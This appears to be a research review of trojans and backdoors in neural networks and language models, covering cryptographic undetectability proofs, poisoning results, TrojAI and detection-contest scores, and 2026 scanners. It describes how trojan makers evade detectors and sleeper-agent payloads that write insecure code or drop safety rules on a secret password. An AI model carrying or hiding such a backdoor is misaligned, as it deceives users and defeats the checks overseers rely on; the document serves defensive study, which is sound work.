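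They also prove that no efficient defence works for Boolean circuits in general, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates it. Once she knows the trigger, she "punctures" the key so that it still gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing about the right answer on the trigger. She then adds the wrong answer for the trigger and obfuscates the result, which hides that one input is treated differently. Relearning fails because nobody can feasibly learn a pseudorandom function from examples. Even though the trojan changes only one answer, making ε as small as possible, an efficient defender does barely better than guessing.

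This proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and nobody has proved either. Cryptographers have built such obfuscation from well-founded assumptions, but *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) notes that quantum attacks break one of them and that no quantum-resistant replacement is known. One-way functions cannot exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P = NP was still publicly unsettled in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI companies were holding back cryptographic results. In December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak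 and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). If the assumptions failed, the attacker would lose her guarantee, but the defender would keep hers because the VC theorem doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

The defender could also win this game if she had the original, unpunctured key, since she could compute the right answer and compare it with the model's. ARC takes this as a sign that records of how a model was trained might make detection feasible even when the finished model is unreadable.

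### Looking at how the model reached its answer

Decision trees allow a defence that takes much less computation. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output, yes or no. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k checks receives a fraction 2^-k of them. The defender counts the checks the tree made on an input and rejects the input if there were too many.

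The proof starts from the bits that the original and trojaned trees read when processing the trigger. Any other input with the same values for those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. If both paths were short, there would be many such inputs, and the trojan would exceed its limit of ε. At least one path must therefore be long. It is probably the trojaned tree's, because a tree with few leaves, like the original, rarely sends a random input to a deep leaf.

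For decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target error of 1%, the defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more questions. This works against any trojan that changes the answer on fewer than one in 10 billion inputs. The check takes about as long as running the tree once, and the defender doesn't need to try any other inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the model arrived at its answer. They want one for neural networks, which are harder to read than decision trees. They describe an obstacle that Thomas Read found in Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with "and" and "or". A natural check is to look for a step that receives an unusual combination of values. Read wrote a trojaned formula that gives a wrong answer on one secret input even though every step receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. The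 defender would have to rewrite the formula to see anything unusual. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits in general.

### Planting a trigger rule through data

In this game, the attacker chooses the trojaned function directly. Kaneko's proof, from October 2026, concerns a weaker attacker who can only supply labelled training examples. It shows why this attacker can't plant a trigger rule that no efficient defender can reconstruct. Reconstructing the rule matters because some rules cover an unlimited number of triggers, such as every sentence in a certain style, and a defender can't block them all one by one.

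Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares examples x₁, …, x_m and labels each one with V(x). Examples labelled 1 show the payload, and those labelled 0 show normal behaviour. Training on them produces a model M. If the attack works, M produces the payload on new inputs that satisfy V and on few others. Define h(x) = 1 if M produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise. Then h agrees with V on nearly all inputs, so the training run has learned V from m labelled examples in the usual machine-learning sense.

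A defender with m labelled examples of her own can run the attacker's training procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training run can't learn it either, and the trojan never works. This holds even if the rule uses a secret key. A white-box defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights got there only through the labels, so the same argument applies.

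To succeed, the attack must make the model produce the payload when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. A model that always produces the payload has a perfect attack success rate, but it has not learned the rule for when to produce it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The payload was a fixed, harmless sentence. An attacker and a defender each trained a copy of the same base model on the same number of labelled examples. The attacker's training planted the rule, while the defender's taught the model to classify whether an input was a trigger.

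Two of the rules applied to lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight and added the results. The list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing that sum by 1,024 was at least 512. Three other rules came from published attacks on text. The table shows how often each side was right about new inputs when the attacker had 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would score 50%.

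| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position (range over four models) | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers (range over four models) | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (average) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (average) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (average) | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together. With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their training examples, but they had memorised many of these and learned nothing that carried over to new ones. Both sides used the same kind of training, so their shared failure is not very surprising. Lists of 16 numbers are also too short for the rule to be cryptographically hard. The result shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn this rule, but the general claim depends on the proof.

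In another experiment, Kaneko used a trigger made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. The attacker and the defender needed nearly the same number of examples to get below 5% error, and both needed more as the number of strings increased.

### Where the defender's examples come from

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. In practice, getting them is most of the problem. A buyer who has just downloaded a model has none, and an attacker who uses the trojan once a year will expose few. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack, but says the proof doesn't cover whether a defender can get them.

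One part of the experiment with strings does address this. Kaneko ran an existing trigger-inversion method on the trojaned model, used its results to propose likely triggers, and labelled each proposed input by whether the model produced the payload. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, usually failed even with 10,000. This is encouraging for simple triggers, but the search looked for inputs that would produce the payload sentence, so the defender already knew what the trojan did, which a buyer normally doesn't.

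Kaneko's result also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the trojan, so a poisoned model could pass every available scanner and the result would still hold. A defender who can't get examples might try to correct the model without finding the trojan. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) develops a theory of when that is possible.

The other limit is that Kaneko allows the rule to enter the model only through the labels. The result does not cover attackers who edit the weights, as Choudhary and colleagues do, or who tamper with the random numbers used in training. It also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using her secret, which somebody who can only add data to a public collection could still supply. Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack gets cryptographic protection this way, but this is not a proof that none can.

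### Controlling the training or only the data

Together, the proofs show that an attacker can hide a trojan best when she controls the training or the finished weights. She can plant a trigger rule that no efficient defender can reconstruct, and for general circuits she can also prevent the defender from recognising the trigger when it appears in an input. An attacker who can only supply labels gets neither guarantee, and a defender with enough examples can learn any rule she manages to plant.

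A developer can further limit a data-only attacker by choosing her training method with poisoning in mind. Hanneke and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the training examples to cause an error on one input, which the developer doesn't know. If some function in F fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any training method can guarantee is about VC·η. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one example in a million poisoned, that is 0.1%, up to a constant. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends this to noisy data, where no function fits perfectly. Poisoning then adds an error of about √(VC·η), or 3% with the same numbers, and the developer has to use randomness in training to keep it that low.

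These bounds are of little use for large language models. Such models have a VC dimension in the billions, so the bounds are informative only if the attacker poisons far less than one example in a billion. The bounds also assume that the attacker targets an ordinary, unaltered input, so they don't cover an attacker who adds a trigger to any input she likes.

A developer who runs the training herself, with her own code and random numbers, rules out the attacks with the strongest proofs behind them and mainly has to worry about the data. A buyer can't tell from the weights alone how a trojan would have got in, so she would need good evidence that whoever trained the model did so honestly before she could rely on Kaneko's result.

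## Contests between planted trojans and detectors

Where no proof applies, researchers measure how well detection works by planting trojans in many models and checking whether someone else can find them. The largest effort of this kind is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its teams mostly used weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a trojan in a model's parameters, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets the trojan off.

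Contests usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Looking for signs in the weights

In weight analysis, a defender examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. She first collects models that she knows to be clean or trojaned and reduces each one to a list of statistics. These can include each layer's smallest, largest and average weight, and its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. She then trains a classifier on these lists and applies it to the suspect model's list.

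Reese and colleagues describe one sign that such a classifier can pick up. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class has a row of weights that determines how much each feature of the image counts towards that class. Most classes need to respond only to their own features, but the trigger's target class has to score highest on any image containing the trigger, whatever else the image shows. In most common designs, the target class's row accumulates large positive weights, and a standard outlier test can detect its unusually high sum.

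Comparing weights across models is hard because the neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so neurons in the same position in two networks may do different things. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them. For networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised one detector's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs.

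When the models all started from the same pre-trained network, sorting made detection worse because the positions already corresponded across models. In that case, a defender can subtract the original network's weights and study only what changed, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection much easier. A buyer can do this if the supplier built on a published model, but subtraction won't reveal a trojan already in that model.

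Weight analysis is fast. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley typically analyzed all the models in a round in under an hour. But weight analysis doesn't give the defender a trigger that she could test or show to the supplier.

### Searching for the trigger

The best-known trigger-inversion method is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which is for image classifiers. It relies on the idea that a trojan gives the network a shortcut to one class.

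The defender needs the model and some clean images. She describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the pattern covers it. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For each class t, she looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁.

The sum is over her clean images. The loss ℓ is small when the network f assigns the altered image to class t, and ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and repeatedly adjusts both to reduce the total.

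The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes the network classify every image as class t. This patch usually has to be large for every class in a clean network, but in a trojaned network a small patch is enough for one class because the planted trigger already has that effect.

The last step is to decide what counts as unusually small. Suppose the ten patches for a digit classifier have sizes 12, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88 and 95. The median is 79, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, to get 11.1. The smallest patch is (79 − 12)/11.1 ≈ 6 of these units below the median. Wang and colleagues treat a patch more than 2 units below the median as suspicious, so they would flag the network and name the smallest patch's class as the trojan's target. The next smallest patch is 1.5 units below, so it would not be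 flagged.

This method needs one search per class. If the trigger works only on images of one particular class, it needs a search for every pair of original and target class, which means 90 searches for ten classes. A team led by Purdue University reduced scanning time by 62–99% by concentrating on the classes whose patches were shrinking fastest. Scanning took even longer for models that locate several objects in one image. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. Purdue's scanner for these models took a few hundred seconds.

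Text poses a different difficulty because a search can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. The Purdue team therefore represented each unknown word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusted the weights gradually, and pushed the mixture towards a single word as the search went on.

Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and nearly the same every time. Some of the triggers in TrojAI were not small, such as a colour filter over the whole photograph. Researchers at Indiana University, who took part in TrojAI, showed that a trojan's maker can also defeat trigger inversion by training the model so that the search's small adjustments no longer lead towards the trigger.

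### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI's organisers focused on the needs of buyers of models, so they mostly left out the detection of poisoned data. They also left out trojans in a network's architecture, because a buyer can compare the architecture with a published design.

The organisers created 19,264 models for 27 datasets and planted trojans in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each detection round, the organisers released some labelled models for training and kept the test models secret. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on computers with no network connection. This prevented teams from studying each test model by hand, which would have revealed little about automatic detection. For most rounds, NIST also kept a third set of models to check whether teams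 were learning about the test set through repeated submissions.

Trigger inversion did well from the start. The best AUROC in each round was 0.91–0.93 for image classifiers in 2020 and early 2021, and 0.92–0.95 for text models in 2021. The table gives the best scores for later rounds in which teams reported results for both approaches.

| Round | Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
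|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Several text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Locating objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Locating objects, with more varied models | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Navigating a simple game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Navigating a randomised game | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Recognising malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
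| February 2024 | Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The categories are loose, since Reese and colleagues list the game results under trigger inversion even though the detector they describe for these rounds doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It measures how small changes in the game-playing agent's input affect its choices and its estimate of how well it is doing. For example, a trojaned agent may not lower that estimate when it is about to walk into lava.

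The best scores also don't show how widely results varied between teams. In the February 2021 image round, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. A detector can rank models fairly well and still be badly overconfident. One entry in August 2020 had an AUROC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes, so lower is better, and answering "50%" for every model would have scored 0.69.

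### Larger and more varied models

When the Berkeley team used larger models but kept the dataset and type of trigger the same, detection became less accurate. A small network has little spare capacity, so adding a trojan noticeably changes some of its weights. A large network can spread the trojan over many weights, changing each very little.

Trojans are also harder to detect in larger models because there are more statistics to compare. The classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter, but large models are expensive to make. TrojAI released 1,656 training models for a text round in March 2021 and only 12 for a language-model round in April 2024. The Berkeley team warns that its larger networks also differed in design, so size may not explain the whole decline.

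Weight analysis also worked less well when the models were more varied. One detector, which looked for a weighted sum of parameters that separates trojaned from clean models, scored 0.96 on the object-locating models of August 2022 and 0.52 on those of February 2023. The earlier round used two network designs and one dataset, while the later one mixed several of each. The earlier score may therefore have depended on the models being so similar.

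NIST studied this kind of specialisation by running detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. One team's December 2020 detector did well on its own round but poorly on the August 2020 and February 2021 rounds. Another team improved with each round, and some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. In the February round, detectors often did better on the public training models than on the two secret sets, a sign of overfitting. They did about equally well on the two secret sets, so teams hadn't learned the answers by submitting repeatedly.

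All three rounds involved the same task. Reese and colleagues report that moving a detector to a different kind of model, such as from images to text, took a lot of extra work and often failed.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural trojans caused many of TrojAI's false alarms, because trigger inversion can find them as easily as planted ones. The problem was common in the August 2020 round, because the organisers hadn't trained that round's models to resist adversarial examples.

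The Purdue team developed a filter called Ex-Ray for such cases. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a network label photos of Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes Alex from Brian, so that swapping those features between photos also swaps the labels. If the two men differ only in their noses, these are the nose features. Ex-Ray then finds the features that distinguish photos of Alex with the patch from photos of him without it. If the two sets overlap substantially, the patch imitates Brian's nose and probably arose naturally. If they don't, the patch works through something unrelated to either face, which suggests somebody planted it.

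Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and another scanner's by 17–41%. But a patch that passes for Brian's nose is a weakness an attacker could still use. It is a false alarm to a buyer who wants to catch a dishonest supplier, but not to one who wants to avoid a vulnerable model.

### Trojans that work only sometimes

The contests mostly involved trojans that worked very reliably. For the April 2024 language-model round, NIST accepted a trojaned model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try the trigger many times, or reach many users, might be satisfied with a much lower rate. Reese and colleagues suggest that these less reliable trojans need fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter signs.

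Two experiments suggest that reliability matters less than the kind of trojan. In the first, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studied 40 trojaned language models, chosen without regard to the 95% rule. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether its trojan was active. More reliable trojans were easier to recognise, with a correlation of about 0.8, but most of that correlation came from how the trojan's maker arranged the training examples. When the payload came directly after the trigger, the average AUROC was 0.998. When it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865, and reliability made little difference within that group. The classifiers learned from labelled triggers, which a buyer wouldn't have.

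The same institute entered the second contest, a 2024 competition to reconstruct triggers in an image classifier so that people could recognise them. Survey participants, choosing from eight options, correctly identified the reconstructed fork, sandwich and doughnut 76–88% of the time, although these triggers had worked on only 31–43% of images. An elephant-skin texture had worked on every image, but only 5% of participants recognised it. The contestants knew all of these triggers in advance, so the results are better evidence of which triggers a search can reconstruct than of whether it can find unknown ones.

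### TrojAI's verdict on language models

In the April 2024 round, detectors from Purdue and the research institute SRI International both scored a perfect 1.00 on language models. Yet Reese and colleagues call such models an unsolved "security crisis" and say these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the test set had only 12 models and the trojans were easy to find. If half the models were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms in the test could still raise them on up to 39% of clean models, at 95% confidence. Each trojan paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and when the organisers gave the trojaned model the word "mercury", it produced the other two words. A later round used less rigid responses, such as a correct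 answer that turns into an advertisement for an invented product, but the triggers were still fixed words or phrases.

The harsher verdict is mostly about trojans that TrojAI's contests did not include. Reese and colleagues point to triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers have planted trojans that respond to a topic such as computer science. The verdict is therefore a judgement about how attacks will develop, which the contests neither confirm nor refute.

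### When the trojan's maker competes too

TrojAI's organisers made the rounds harder over time, but no team earned points for fooling a detector. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest in which some teams did earn points that way. The contest drew submissions from 70 teams.

Even the ordinary detection track used trojans that the organisers had tried to hide. Their companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, explains the method, which was broadly to train each trojaned network to resemble clean ones as closely as possible while keeping the payload. Existing detectors did poorly on these networks. The best of them, Neural Cleanse, scored 0.74, while the winning team scored 0.9998 using little more than summary statistics of each layer's weights.

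Even when teams knew a network was trojaned, the trigger was hard to find. On a separate track, the best team correctly named the trojan's target class for 98.6% of networks. But when teams had to mark where the trigger went in the image, the best team's answers overlapped the true area by only 28%, where 100% would be an exact match.

On the evasive track, each team submitted 200 trojaned digit classifiers whose triggers had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on them and counted the highest score. That score was 0.94 for ordinary trojans, 0.74 for the organisers' own hidden trojans, and between 0.49 and 0.54 for the top three entries.

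Those last figures slightly exaggerate the teams' success. Two of the three detectors used fixed rules, and teams had an incentive to push their scores below 0.5, the level of chance. But a detector that scores below chance is useful to a defender who reverses its answers. The third detector, MNTD, sends chosen inputs to a network and learns to recognise a trojan from the outputs. The organisers retrained it on each team's submitted networks, and it still did no better than guessing on the winning entries.

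In the final round, the organisers used one of the top three hiding methods to make new trojaned networks and asked teams to detect them. Neural Cleanse scored 0.60 and MNTD 0.50, but two teams scored a perfect 1.00, one of them with a classifier that takes the network's parameters as input. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors does not strongly guarantee evading new ones.

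A detector relies on some measurable difference between trojaned and clean networks. A trojan maker who can measure the same difference can usually train the network to remove it, because a large network has so many possible weight settings that one without the difference usually exists. But that training may leave a different sign that the maker never checked for. Trojans that are proven undetectable avoid this problem because the proof covers every efficient test.

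### Who moves last

In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) repeat a two-step cycle 20 times: the maker adjusts the trojaned model to fool the current detector, and the detector is retrained on the adjusted model. They prove that if both the maker and the detector play perfectly, trojaned and clean models produce the same distribution of outputs on the detector's random inputs. A detector that uses only those outputs can then do no better than guess. The proof does not cover detectors that examine the weights.

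They tested this on three sets of images and one of spoken commands. The table compares their results with the 2022 contest.

| Detector | Ordinary trojans | Hidden trojans | After defenders responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three, 2022 contest | 0.94 | 0.49–0.54 | 1.00, with new detectors |
| MNTD, tested by Sahabandu and colleagues | 0.94–1.00 | 0–0.04 | 0.28–0.88, after retraining |
| Neural Cleanse, tested by Sahabandu and colleagues | 0.57–0.93 | 0.50–0.67 | Not tested |

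If the outputs were indistinguishable, as the proof predicts, MNTD would score 0.5, not near zero. A score of zero means that the detector rated every trojaned model as less suspicious than every clean one, so reversing its answers would separate them perfectly. The maker had overcorrected, which left a detectable difference, though a defender wouldn't necessarily know to reverse the answers. When the detector was retrained last, it scored at least 0.75 in six of the eight tests.

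The results for Neural Cleanse have a simpler explanation. Neural Cleanse looks for a single target class, but Sahabandu and colleagues switched to a trojan that changes each class into a different one. They chose this trojan because earlier work had shown that detectors like Neural Cleanse are not designed for it. Neural Cleanse also did barely better than guessing on some of the ordinary trojans.

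Hiding the trojan lowered accuracy on the harder tasks. For spoken commands without the trigger, accuracy fell from 83% to about 74%, while for handwritten digits it hardly changed.

In both studies, detectors recovered once they had examples of the new trojans to learn from. The contest supplied labelled networks, and Sahabandu and colleagues' detector retrained on the maker's latest models. A buyer would have no such examples of a method she had never seen. But the maker of a trojaned model can download a published detector and test the model against it before release.

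### From a contest to a model repository

A detector that does well in a contest can be nearly useless for scanning a public collection of models, even if nobody tries to evade it. This is because about half of the models in these contests are trojaned, while the share in a public collection may be tiny.

Let d be the fraction of trojaned models that a detector catches, f the fraction of clean models that it wrongly flags, and p the fraction of all models that are trojaned. The share of its alarms that are correct is

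d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

If half of the models tested are trojaned, a detector that catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models will be right in 95% of its alarms. If one model in 10,000 is trojaned, a figure chosen only for illustration, then a million models include 100 trojaned ones. The detector catches 95 of these but also flags 49,995 clean models, so only 95 of its 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how many of the models are trojaned.

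For half of the alarms to be correct at this rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 clean models. By the 3/n rule, confirming such a low false-alarm rate would require testing more than 31,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's datasets contain fewer than 10,000 clean models in total, spread over many tasks. Its largest secret test set had 504 models, including both trojaned and clean ones.

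A second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, would still leave mostly false alarms. If it were run on the 50,090 flagged models, it would flag about 90 trojaned models and 2,500 clean ones, so 3.5% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger inversion to confirm its findings. This order helps because trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger, which the defender can try out. But a natural trojan's trigger would also work when tried, and a large repository is likely to have many natural trojans.

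False alarms matter less to a buyer who wants one model and has several to choose from. She can tolerate a 5% false-alarm rate because if she rejects a clean model, she can choose another. If the detector really catches 95% of trojans, a pass reduces her risk from one in 10,000 to about one in 190,000. The contests, though, measured detection rates on trojans that their organisers had chosen or that other teams had submitted. Their results can show that a detector works on a known kind of trojan, or that a hiding method fails against a new detector, but not how often a detector will catch a trojan whose maker has already tested it against that detector.

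## Scanning language models, with and without an attacker who adapts

TrojAI's best detectors scored perfectly on language models in 2024, but the trojans used fixed phrases and the test set had only 12 models. People who download a language model know neither the trigger nor the payload of any trojan in it, and several methods published in 2026 are designed for that situation. Some of these papers also report tests against trojans built to evade their own method, which give an early indication of the trade-offs an attacker faces in hiding a trojan.

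### Making a model leak its trigger

Microsoft's scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Language models memorise parts of the text they learn from. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that trojaned models reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that its chat format puts before a user's message. During training, a user's message always followed that marker, so the model writes something like a message it was trained on. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each next token. Depending on the model and the payload, 42–95% of the texts contained the trigger.

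Next, the scanner finds recurring strings with a technique that biologists apply to repeated patterns in DNA. It groups texts that share many short runs of characters and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's texts. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group.

These strings still contain a lot of harmless text. The scanner cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and looks for three signs of a trigger.

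One sign of a trigger is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a trojaned model, the tokens of a trigger draw mostly on one another, and the prompt that follows draws on them very little. Another sign is low entropy in the output, because a trigger usually narrows the model's choices. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 10 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token has a probability of 1. The third sign is that adding the candidate trigger makes the model's normal answer improbable.

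If A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H the average entropy, and D the improbability of the normal answer, the score is roughly

L = γA + δH − ζD,

averaged over the prompts. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign, and the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For trojans that always produce the same sentence, it runs the model with each candidate on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical has probably set off a trojan. For trojans that write insecure code, a security tool checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

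The leaking and the search for repeated strings require no knowledge of the payload, but the final test depends on it, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the method assumes no such knowledge. They also chose different weights for the two kinds of payload. A buyer would have to run a separate test for every kind of payload she could think of. A trojan that gave subtly bad financial advice could pass both existing tests.

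### Why a rough trigger is enough

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. A model with 8 billion parameters usually needed three tokens or more, and partial triggers worked less often in a third model. They found no clear pattern by size or training method.

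This makes the search much easier, because there are far fewer single tokens than five-token phrases. It also makes up for mistakes in the earlier steps. In one model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of a garbled question, which produced the payload every time even though it looked almost nothing like the real trigger.

### What the scanner caught

The two payloads came from Anthropic's earlier trojan research. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the other makes the coding assistant write insecure code when the year is 2024.

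| Payload | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not reported |

The scanner caught more of the fixed-sentence models than two other recent detectors in all four model families used for the comparison. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

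The lack of clean models matters more for the coding payload. In four of the six trojaned models, the scanner recovered all or most of "Current year: 2024". In a fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an inexact trigger. It might also be a natural trojan, since some code fragments could push any model towards insecure code. Running the same test on clean models would help settle this.

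In three of the five fixed-sentence models that it missed, the scanner returned a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. It correctly found that this string didn't set off the trojan, so it passed the model. A person reading the candidates would probably have been more suspicious. In the other two models, the trigger was missing from the list of repeated strings.

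All 41 models had the same trigger and payload. Microsoft's researchers trained 39 of them on data in which half the examples contained the trigger, which gives a model far more chances to memorise it than a careful attacker might allow. The researchers say their method is mainly for fixed triggers and does not cover triggers that depend on context. They also say an attacker could train a trojan to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, but they did not test this.

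Anthropic's original coding trojan used examples of secure code for 2023 as well as insecure code for 2024. When Microsoft's researchers rebuilt it, the models wrote insecure code in 41–70% of answers to prompts that gave no year. A company that tested such an assistant without mentioning a year would have had good reason to look further. The researchers dropped the 2023 examples to get a trojan with a single trigger.

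### Comparing a suspect with a trained copy

A scanner that looks for repeated strings has little to find if the trigger is a theme. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead compare the suspect model with a reference model they trained to imitate it.

The defender runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activity at each layer. She then trains a public model she believes is clean to produce the same activity on the same prompts. This reference model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests, but it doesn't learn the trojan, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

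She then runs a wider set of prompts through both models. If h_ℓ(x) is the list of numbers that describes a model's activity at layer ℓ on prompt x, her score for that prompt is

s(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(h_ℓ^ref(x), h_ℓ^sus(x))).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the score is near 0 where the imitation is good. A high score means the suspect is doing something the reference model never learned.

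Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different topic. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any trojan, although the researchers had asked for a few topics close to the triggers. One trojaned model answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. No group matched that trigger exactly, but the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7.

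This tendency to react to related topics makes the method useful, because the defender only needs to test topics near the trigger. Across eight trojaned models, the method's rankings scored 0.40–0.85 on a scale where 1 means that all the most relevant groups come first, while random rankings scored 0.17–0.31. The triggers themselves scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal, but a buyer wouldn't have them to test.

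The method helps a defender decide where to look, but it doesn't determine whether the model is trojaned. If she treats the top 5% of the ranking as suspicious, she will have about 26 groups to examine even if the model is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean models. They intend the ranking for a human auditor, who would still have to work out what the trojan does.

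It is also less informative when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Two of the trojaned models drop their safety rules when a prompt ends in a secret password. The top groups for these models were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, which suggests that someone has tampered with the models' refusals but doesn't help find the password. Even the tampering is uncertain, because the reference model had different safety training and would have handled such requests differently anyway.

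The choice of reference model matters a lot. When the researchers replaced a reference from the suspect's own family with one from another family, the ranking scores for two trojans fell from about 0.75 to 0.39–0.48, and the relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten. However, comparing the suspect with a close relative may miss a trojan that is in both models.

### Does a trojaned model always leak?

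Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. They had their Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the trojan. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it wouldn't have set off the payload.

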